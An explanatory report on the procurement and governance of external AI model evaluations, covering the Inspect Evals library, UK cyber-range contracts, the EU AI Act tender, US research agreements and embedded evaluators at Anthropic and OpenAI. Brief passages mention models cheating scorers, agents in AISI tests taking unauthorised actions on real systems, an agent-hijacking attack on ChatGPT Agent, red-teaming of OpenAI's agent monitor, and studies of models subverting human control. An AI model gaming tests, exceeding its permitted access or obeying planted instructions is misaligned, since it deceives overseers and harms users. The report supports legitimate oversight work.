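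When choosing which benchmarks to add first, the maintainers prefer well-cited work from major AI companies or academic groups, with a clear method and published results to compare against. They also look for benchmarks hard enough to tell the strongest models apart, and favour agent tasks over question-and-answer tests. They give some priority to abilities that the collection covers poorly. These criteria are sensible for a shared library, but preferring well-cited work favours tests that have been public for some time.

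Volunteers work in groups of five to ten for five weeks under a technical project manager. After a week of training, each writes a plan covering the benchmark's scope, method and scoring, which the manager and another volunteer review. They then write a draft, which goes through a similar review, and submit the code with a report on the evaluation. Volunteers also work in pairs to test each other's versions. People outside these groups can contribute too, and the maintainers publish a list of the benchmarks they most want.

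Volunteers check a new version by running a frontier model on it and comparing the score with the published one. The two should agree to within 5%. To limit costs, volunteers often use a random subset, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data, which weakens the check considerably. If the true score is 70% and the subset has 100 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a correct version would miss the published score by more than five points over a quarter of the time. A faulty version could also pass by luck. Abbas and colleagues report that mismatches are fairly common because papers often leave out details such as a model's exact settings. Agent benchmarks are even harder to check, since they have few tasks and a model may fail all of them. Volunteers then have to read the logs for fixable faults.

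In a funding appeal from autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact listed UK AISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and the US centre, then called CAISI, among the users of Inspect Evals. A team can run a familiar benchmark before testing a new model to confirm that its equipment is working, or during the test to check a surprising result. An AISI researcher wrote that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. Arcadia collected these testimonials to raise money, so they are not a neutral sample, but it also openly acknowledged complaints.

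Six people at AISI and two at CAISI had sent detailed feedback. Users did not fully trust the evaluations and were repeating quality checks themselves. Some evaluations crashed, and others failed without warning, for instance because a tool was badly set up or a model had found a way to cheat the scorer. An update to outside software could break an evaluation or quietly change how it worked. Arcadia attributed these problems to researchers writing benchmark code for their own papers, with little incentive to make it fit for uses such as testing a model before release.

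Volunteers create continuing work for paid staff, who review their code and fix faults for as long as institutes rely on the evaluations. AISI has paid for development and maintenance, while the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported coordinating volunteers. Arcadia put the work it had delivered under AISI contracts since January 2025 at about £110,000. For September to November, it asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. AISI's budget allowed for 1.2, which left the project with about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most requests on schedule. Private donors filled the gap with $50,000. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder should be giving hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

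By September 2025 Inspect Evals had more than 90 evaluations. The £110,000 works out to about £1,200 each, but comparing this with the bounty's £3,000–15,000 is misleading. Dozens of the evaluations existed before the contracts began, and the figure leaves out the volunteers' time and the cost of creating the original benchmarks. A bounty author can also supply a new task that nobody else has seen, whereas everything in Inspect Evals is public. Abbas and colleagues would like a trusted system for sharing private test sets, but no standard one existed at the time of their paper.

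## How do governments hire specialist firms to build evaluations?

Volunteers and bounty authors are unlikely to build a private replica of a company's whole network, with a worked example of an attack and human results for comparison. An institute that wants one has to hire a firm, under a contract that describes the test before it is built. The UK has signed a series of such contracts, mostly for cybersecurity. The EU divided one tender into six parts. The US also buys evaluations, but it has used research agreements too, under which the government does not pay its partner.

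### The British contracts

DSIT awards contracts on AISI's behalf and publishes notices of them. The table lists ten contracts for evaluations and closely related research. It leaves out the £2.3 million fund that Smarter Society administered.

| Supplier | Awarded | Value | Work | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 18 September 2023 | £406,100 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities | Direct award |
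| Pattern Labs | 15 January 2024 | £195,434, later £293,151 | Cyber evaluation, analysis of safeguards, advice | Direct award |
| Rethink Priorities | 15 February 2024 | £155,012 | Suites of evaluation tasks | Direct award |
| Pattern Labs | 17 September 2024 | £459,000 | Plan and question sets for cyber misuse, advice | Call-off |
| Hack The Box | 12 December 2024 | £590,500 | Cyber ranges for critical infrastructure | Call-off |
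| SpecOps | 10 January 2025 | £999,600 | Cyber ranges for enterprise networks | Call-off |
| RAND Europe | 23 January 2025 | £692,955 | Studies of how much AI helps cyberattackers | Call-off |
| Rethink Priorities | 1 July 2025 | £5,000,000 | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy | Call-off |
| Prolific | 21 August 2025 | £5,000,000 | Participants and a platform for human studies | Call-off |
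| RAND Europe | 19 December 2025 | £348,959 | Ways to monitor AI risks to infrastructure | Call-off |

Trail of Bits is a security consultancy, and Hack The Box runs online hacking exercises. Pattern Labs has since renamed itself Irregular. Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit research group, and Prolific recruits paid participants for studies.

The ten contracts come to about £13.9 million, and the two from summer 2025 make up £10 million of that. In one of those two, DSIT (2025) hired Prolific to provide participants rather than tests, for about 20 human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI model helps people with a task, and for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people. At an average of 200 participants for four hours each, the uplift studies alone require about 16,000 participant hours. RAND Europe's January 2025 contract was to design and run uplift studies on the cyber threats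 that most worry AISI, considering attackers of varying ability, according to DSIT (2025).

Published values are only a rough guide to what DSIT paid. In the order form for the Hack The Box contract, DSIT (2024) estimated the first year's charges at £754,166 for the purpose of limiting liability, while the award notice gives £590,500. VAT doesn't explain the gap, since adding 20% to the lower figure gives only £708,600. The end date in the form is 31 March 2025, three months earlier than in the notice, so DSIT may have extended the contract. Pattern Labs' first contract certainly grew, as DSIT (2024) amended its notice in April 2024 to give a new end date and a value 50% higher.

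Under another contract, DSIT asked for non-public capture-the-flag exercises, a simulation of a full attack, and scenarios that test how easily an attacker can get an agent past its safeguards. A copy of the notice on Stotles lists neither the supplier nor the price.

None of the awards DSIT has published in 2026 seems to be for building agent tests. In January, RAND Europe began its second contract, to find ways to spot risks as infrastructure operators adopt advanced AI (DSIT, 2026). DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) sets up a centre to speed up the creation of testing tools, with a focus on highly capable systems. In June, DSIT (2026) gave Avella Security a short contract to continue its security and programme support at AISI. AISI may be getting its new evaluations under the £5 million Rethink Priorities contract, or the notices may be late, as with the SpecOps award, which DSIT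 published eight weeks after the contract had ended.

### Direct award or competition

In a direct award, the department chooses a supplier without competition. The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 allowed this if competition was "absent for technical reasons". DSIT used that exception for its contract with Trail of Bits, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), and its first contract with Rethink Priorities, *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024). A third notice on Find a Tender, the government's site for larger contracts, records a direct award to the American research organisation FutureHouse in January 2024. Apart from the supplier's name, the justification is the same sentence in all three notices, that only this supplier can provide the services "owing to technical reasons", without further explanation.

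The government may well have had good reasons to award contracts directly. The Trail of Bits contract covered the second and third months of a phase of work, so a different firm would probably have had to start again. Few companies had any experience of testing frontier models in 2023, and the government was in a hurry. A direct award is quick (Pattern Labs started 17 days after DSIT chose it), and only one company has to read a document that reveals what the government fears.

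Without competing bids, though, the department has no rival price to compare, and outsiders cannot check that the chosen firm was the only one able to do the work. In February 2024, DSIT held that only Rethink Priorities could supply its suites of tasks. Less than a year and a half later, DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized firms. Those bids make the one-sentence justification from 2024 look weak, but they do not show that DSIT was wrong, because the later contract was broader and worth about 32 times as much, and the market had had time to grow. Rethink Priorities won the second contract too. It may have submitted the best bid, but it had also had a chance to learn what AISI likes.

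The alternative in the table is a call-off. The government keeps a list of approved AI suppliers (RM6200), and departments invite bids from firms on it. This takes less time than a fully open tender because the suppliers have already passed the basic checks and accepted standard terms. On Contracts Finder, the label covers "a mini-competition or direct purchase" from the list, so a call-off may have been awarded without competition. DSIT received 18 bids for the Rethink Priorities contract and two for Prolific's, but its notices for the other call-offs don't include the number of bids.

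Find a Tender's headings can also make a competitive award look uncontested. Eighteen organisations bid for the £5 million Rethink Priorities contract, but DSIT filed it under awards made without a prior call for competition because a call-off needs no new public advertisement.

DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks in that competition, price 20%, and social value (wider benefits such as jobs and training) 10%. Suppose two bidders tie on social value. The first scores 85 out of 100 for quality and asks for £5 million, and the second scores 75 and asks for £4 million. A common method gives the cheapest bid 100 for price and marks the others in proportion, so the first bid gets 80. On quality and price together, the first bid gets 0.7 × 85 + 0.2 × 80 = 75.5 points and the second gets 0.7 × 75 + 0.2 × 100 = 72.5, so the first wins despite costing a quarter more. This weighting seems sensible for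 work whose quality is hard to judge after delivery, although it relies on DSIT being able to judge quality from a written bid.

Although firms competed for the contract, its final value was twice DSIT's initial estimate of £2.5 million. The notice does not explain the difference.

Direct awards have continued on a small scale. AISI used one in October 2025 to have SaferAI, a French nonprofit, review its risk assessment methods, and Avella Security's contract was another. The Procurement Act 2023 requires departments to announce newer direct awards before signing them. DSIT announced Avella's on 16 June 2026 and published the award notice six days later, which gave rivals some chance to object.

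### What AISI asked for in a cyber range

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people can practise attacks without harming anyone. AISI wanted ranges for agents, so DSIT (2025) asked Hack The Box for realistic networks and scenarios in which an agent would have to carry out a complete attack on critical national infrastructure. DSIT (2025) asked SpecOps for the same with enterprise networks, the ordinary internal networks of large organisations. Apart from the setting, the two specifications are nearly identical in wording.

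Suppose a supplier models a range on the library service's head office. The agent starts with one branch employee's password. It has to find the file server, recover an administrator's password from a badly protected backup, use it to enter the loans database, and copy out one marked record. The range needs several machines with believable files and users, and enough irrelevant material that the route is not obvious.

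The range must work with Inspect so that AISI can connect any model to it and collect the same logs as from its other tests. The supplier does not have to build an agent, because AISI brings its own. AISI can therefore run the same agent on ranges from different firms, so a lower score on one range cannot be due to a worse scaffold. However, a supplier who has never put an agent on the network may miss faults that only an agent would meet, such as a program that waits for somebody to click a window.

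Each task must come with a "solver", which here means a worked solution, and AISI receives all of them. For the library range, the solver might be a script that performs the four steps in order, and AISI can rerun it after any repair. A working solver would show that the task can be solved, but, as with the library task's leaked table, it would not reveal a shortcut, such as an administrator's password accidentally left in a log file.

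DSIT also stipulated that suppliers should not test the task details "on any model with logging". This most naturally means they must not show a task to a model whose operator keeps a copy of the conversation, since the copy could end up in training data. The rule is hard to reconcile with AISI's general standard for autonomy tasks, which requires a task's author to try it on a frontier model and read the logs for faults. A range supplier could use an open-weight model on its own machines, or an operator that agreed to keep no copy. Otherwise no frontier model would try the range until it reached AISI, and AISI's staff would have to discover any broken tools themselves. DSIT evidently thought a leak was the greater danger, and it was probably right, because such a network takes months to build and can't easily be replaced.

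The grader must be automatic and report in detail how far the model got. These details serve the same purpose as the subtasks that AISI recommends for long tasks. If an agent gets through each of the library range's four stages 70% of the time, it will complete the whole attack in about 24% of runs. In ten runs, it has more than a one-in-four chance of succeeding at most once. Counting only full successes would then make the agent look nearly harmless, while a record of each stage would show that it reached the file server in most runs.

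Finally, the supplier must provide human baselines and estimate the expertise each task requires. An agent that completes a task that would defeat a student and take a professional two days is more worrying than one that completes a task a student could do in an afternoon. Good baselines take a lot of time, since five professionals working two eight-hour days each would spend 80 hours on a single scenario. The published specification sets no minimum number of people for a baseline. SpecOps' contract ran for only seven weeks, from 13 March to 30 April 2025. Unless the firm had prepared a good deal in advance, it had little time to design, build and solve the networks, write graders and then watch other people attack the networks.

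Under its order form, Hack The Box could send an invoice after a preparatory phase and then after each scenario, and DSIT would approve payment once a scenario was successfully complete. Missing two agreed deliverables within a month would count as a critical failure. The form also provides for deductions from the price for poor service, but it doesn't state a cap on them, because the template's instruction to insert a value was never replaced. The company therefore carried some risk, but less than a bounty author, because it had a signed contract and could bill for its preparation.

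Neither notice gives the number of scenarios, so the price per scenario can't be calculated or compared with the £3,000–15,000 that AISI offered for a bounty task. AISI has since published results showing how far models get through ranges of this type.

In the Pattern Labs call-off of September 2024, DSIT (2024) wanted a plan for a comprehensive set of evaluations of cyber misuse, with an argument for why it was comprehensive, and then the evaluations themselves, which the notice describes as sets of questions. Pattern Labs would also advise on using them and comment on other evaluations that DSIT produced. AISI was paying partly for help deciding what to test, whereas it had already made that decision in the range contracts.

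### The EU's tender in six lots

The European Commission's tender *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* rests on three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether companies comply. Article 92 allows it to evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, meaning those serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a company to take corrective measures, reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The Commission could therefore use a contractor's test as evidence for keeping a model off the European market, a use that AISI's tests do not have.

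MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported on 2 May 2025 that the Commission had opened the tender. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000. SamuelK (2025), who works for a company that helps bidders, lists the values of the separate lots in the post *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, and they add up to that total.

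| Lot | Subject | Value | Contractor publicly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | Consortium led by FAR.AI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | None found |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | None found |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
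| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | €1.08 million | None found |

The contractors for lots 1 to 5 have broadly the same duties. Each contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, specific scenarios and thresholds, which are meant to determine which evaluations are worth having. It then builds new tools that are "private to the Commission" and fits existing public evaluations into the same scheme. It also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, briefs the Commission on new developments, and does more complicated work on request, such as uplift studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This gives a small agency a lot of help, but because the same firm helps choose the scenarios and builds the tests for them, a danger it overlooks in the workshops is likely to be missing from the tests too.

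Lot 6 is for software, cloud support and a method for running many kinds of benchmark, especially complicated ones in which an agent interacts with an environment. SamuelK gives browsers and operating systems as examples. Inspect already does roughly this and is free, so a contractor could build on it and spend the money on the connections, security and computing power that the Commission needs. The lots run at the same time, so unless the Commission sets a common format early, the other contractors may build tools that the Lot 6 interface cannot run. AISI avoided this problem by naming Inspect in its specifications.

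The contractors for loss of control and for the agentic interface, the two lots closest to agent testing, do not seem to have been named publicly. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists the members for lot 1. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and red-teaming, leads the consortium. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI handles risk modelling and governance. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of CBRN weapons, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering. The work lasts three years.

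SecureBio (2026) says that, for its share of the work, it will adapt its existing evaluations, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones where there are gaps. It will also check quality and measure how human experts perform. SecureBio had already won a contract from CAISSI for similar evaluations, and SaferAI has worked for AISI. Governments on both sides of the Atlantic draw on the same organisations, evidently because there are few suppliers.

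Lot 5 went to a more traditional consultancy, Technopolis Group. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark among the collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Lot 5 project runs from January 2026 until the end of 2028.

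### Research agreements and orders in the US

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to evaluate models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the two would jointly develop the tests, covering areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could have its model tested once and then choose whether to share the results with government institutes around the world, so it could keep an alarming result from the government. The plan would extend testing to smaller developers without requiring the institute to build more capacity.

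The legal form is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Each side contributes staff, knowledge or equipment, but American law does not let the government pay its partner. Scale, which also sells training data to AI developers, therefore has to benefit in other ways, perhaps through reputation or later contracts.

The first benchmark from the partnership, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm, such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The government chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with.

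Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. If each model answered every question once, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the best models' lead is much too large to be luck. More surprisingly, models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dual-use. A high rate of answers is not necessarily a fault, because a model that refused every such question would be useless to honest chemists. But Scale also expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and it found no such pattern.

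In DualChem, the model only answers questions, so it is not an agent test. The model does not have to order materials, operate software or recover from a failed step. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, described the aim as learning how much help a novice could get from a model, but accuracy on questions is only indirect evidence of that. A novice might not know what to ask, or might be unable to follow a correct answer. The studies for which AISI hired RAND Europe and Prolific address this more directly, because they have people use the model.

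CAISI made a second research agreement on 27 March 2026, with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data held by different organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on ways to run an evaluation when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends a program to the organisation that holds the data, which inspects the program, runs it on its own computers and returns only the agreed result. A developer could then have its model tested without handing it over. Hiding the questions from the developer as well is harder, because a model has to receive a question to answer it, and solving this is presumably one aim of the research.

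The US centre can also buy tests. G2Xchange's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* reproduces a call, open to all bidders, for firms to sign basic ordering agreements. These set the terms in advance but commit the government to nothing until it places an order. They last one year, with four optional one-year extensions. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) lists an award to Battelle, a large research contractor, on 14 August 2025. Signature Science (2025) announced another agreement that October, with a $3 million ceiling on orders. The ceiling does not show how much the centre has ordered.

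These agreements, like DualChem, are about chemistry and biology. The clearest American request for agent evaluations has come from the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Executive Gov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports a call for evaluation software that can run agentic and adversarial tests in a simulated environment. The call resembles lot 6 of the EU tender, but for military customers.

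### Secrecy, ownership, competition and speed

AISI set the strictest secrecy conditions of any buyer here. Besides following the rule about logging, Hack The Box had to sign a security aspects letter, which tells a supplier what is sensitive and how to protect it. The EU's new tools are also meant to be private, but at least six organisations are working on lot 1, and each one adds people and computers that could leak a test. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the DualChem data is held out so that models have never seen it. But Scale has run the questions on some 30 models. When a developer runs the model on its own servers, those servers receive the questions, and whether the questions remain unseen depends on what the developer agreed to keep. Every institute that tests closed models eventually faces this problem, however careful its supplier was.

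It is less clear who owns the results of this work. AISI at least holds the ranges' solutions, so it can maintain the tasks without the supplier. Hack The Box's order form adopts the government's standard terms, but five special terms override them, and DSIT has blacked out three of those. A company might reasonably ask to reuse parts of a network it had built for AISI in its commercial exercises, but the public cannot tell whether Hack The Box may do so. The EU's phrase "private to the Commission" covers who may see a tool, not who owns it. In the American partnership, both sides develop the benchmark, but Scale announced DualChem and ran the models. Fenkell wants the government to analyse the findings and make the policy decisions, and says that Scale could build similar tests in any other field. A government that repeatedly accepted such offers would come to depend on one company for its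 tests, and would have no purchase price to help it judge the arrangement.

Competitive tenders are useful only if good suppliers bid. SamuelK complained that EU contracts on AI tend to go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork but not the subject, and advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner before bidding. SamuelK's employer sells help with bids, so it has a financial interest in this view. The outcome of the tender only partly supports it. A consultancy with previous Commission work won lot 5, but specialists in AI safety and biosecurity won lot 1 as a consortium, much as the post recommended. The British list of approved suppliers also seems open to small organisations, since 13 of the 18 bidders for the £5 million contract were small or medium-sized. The Scale partnership grew out of the company's own contacts with the institute, and there is no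 sign that rivals had a chance to compete for it.

The British call-offs were the fastest competitive route. Work began between one and five months after the bid deadline. RAND Europe had both the shortest wait, 31 days for its infrastructure contract, and the longest, 153 days for its uplift studies. SpecOps was due to finish about four months after its bid deadline. These figures exclude the time spent writing the specification and preparing bids. At Scale and the US institute, 20 months passed between the announcement of the partnership and its first benchmark, which consists of questions and needs no simulated network. The EU took about eight months to go from an open tender to the first contractor's opening meeting. That meeting came seven months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and the contractors had to hold their risk workshops before they knew which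 new tests to build.

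## Whom do external evaluators answer to, and what may they see?

Hack The Box could build networks for AISI without seeing any of the models that would later attack them. But running the test requires access to a model, and the most capable ones are kept on their developers' servers. What an evaluator can learn and publish depends on who arranged that access and what they agreed to in return.

### Four arrangements

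The table gives the usual terms for four kinds of evaluator. Individual contracts vary.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who owns the tests | Who may block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor hired by a government | The government | The government, which gets it from the developer | Depends on the contract | The government |
| Evaluator hired or admitted by a developer | The developer, or donors | The developer | The evaluator, unless it is reviewing the developer's own tests | The developer, to a varying extent |
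| Government institute with a voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | The developer | The institute | Depends on the agreement |
| Auditor required by law | Normally the audited company | The company, under a legal duty | The auditor, or whoever sets the audit standard | Depends on the law |

The European Commission's contractors work for a client that can demand access to a model. British and American contractors are in a weaker position because their clients can only pass on what a developer has volunteered. The table also shows why payment alone is a poor measure of independence: an evaluator who takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to enter the building, read a document or publish a result.

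### Testing by voluntary agreement

The American centre announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

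Developers often supply these models with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. That lets the government test a model against threats it won't describe in public, but the public is unlikely to see those results.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one result of such access. The centre's staff studied ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, before its release and later attacked the released version. They found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other defences. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack could take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the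 user on other websites, and it worked about half the time.

A company and an institute both gain from a test like that, but their interests could diverge much more over a finding that counts against releasing a model at all. NIST's announcement covers information sharing and voluntary product improvements, but not a duty to publish results or a power to delay a release.

Britain's system is voluntary too. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI already receives recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Later that month, agents in AISI's cyber tests took unauthorised actions on real systems, which made the question of legislation more urgent. In August the government had still neither committed to a legal duty nor ruled one out, according to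 eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

A legal duty could reach companies that Narayan did not name, such as Meta and xAI. But Parliament would have to define what a company must hand over, which eWEEK notes could be the bare model or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. If the law covered only the model, AISI would have to supply a scaffold, which might be weaker than the one the company sells. A carelessly drafted law could even make access worse, because a company might comply by sending the public version, with its safeguards, the day before release.

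### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that, unlike other testers, they can watch a model develop during training, question staff directly, and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed as well, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

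Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. However, Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when they really matter.

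A month later, OpenAI signed up four organisations for separate jobs, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether training encourages a model to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke it to try, whether it has tried during internal use, and whether its written reasoning would reveal such an attempt. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, has six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

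In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. The blogger also objected that none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce's staff can use at least one internal-only model and read models' raw reasoning, but OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

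Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about a manager's decision would probably keep quiet under that rule. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

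Three former OpenAI safety researchers quoted by thezvi regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to, given what Altman had already said in public.

### Rights to publish

| Evaluator and host | What the host can keep out of public view | Can the evaluator discuss redactions? |
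|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Everything beyond a broad summary | No |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anything, since publication needs approval | Only with approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Yes, and it can dispute them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Yes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | All results on internal-only models, and other non-public information | Yes, if they affected its conclusions |

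CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, with similar publishing rights but access like an employee's.

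The oldest arrangement in the table was also the most restrictive. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, while the public got a summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose whether OpenAI had cut anything from that summary, so readers cannot tell whether it is complete or heavily edited. By November, Apollo and Transluce had both secured the right to explain how redactions affect their conclusions. This does little harm to a company, since the redacted material stays hidden, and it helps readers judge how far to rely on what is left.

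An evaluator that is free to publish its conclusions might still be barred from publishing much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project that began before the embedding, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

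Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is a good one here, because others could use a precise account of what speeds up AI research to speed up their own. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the text was redacted for each reason. They have to trust METR, which has at least commented on such decisions before, judging the redactions in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance (METR, 2025).

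Transluce can't report anything publicly about internal-only models, which could include OpenAI's most capable ones. Its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

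### What the law requires

None of these companies had a legal duty to admit anybody on these terms. Europe's nearest equivalent to such a duty is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and failed to appoint one, although in that case they must allow for the extra uncertainty. So the code's drafters expected evaluators to be scarce. They also let the company choose the evaluator, but the AI Office can run its own evaluation if it distrusts the result.

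Illinois has gone further than any other American state. A law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers will no longer be able to decline an audit, but if they pick and pay their auditors, as companies do for their financial accounts, they will keep some influence over who audits them.

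An auditor also needs clear claims or standards to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that somebody could cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence itself made public because standards are hard to develop from opaque judgements. An Illinois auditor in 2028 could probably establish whether a company ran the tests it had promised, but would find it much harder to confirm that those tests justify calling a model safe, unless the science improves a good deal first.

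### The same organisations on both sides

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has said that a third party's legitimacy comes partly from having no conflicts of interest, including when it chooses which risks to test. That standard looks hard to meet in a market where some evaluators work with both AI developers and governments. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessment, and it also works with AISI and assists the European AI Office. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its partners in outside testing. Pattern Labs had won two contracts from AISI the year before.

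SecureBio is probably in the most delicate position. It is helping to build the Commission's private tests for biological risk, which could provide grounds for restricting Claude in Europe. It also reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic decides whether to publish that review. There is no sign that SecureBio has softened anything, but a Commission official reading its work would want to know that Anthropic is also a client.

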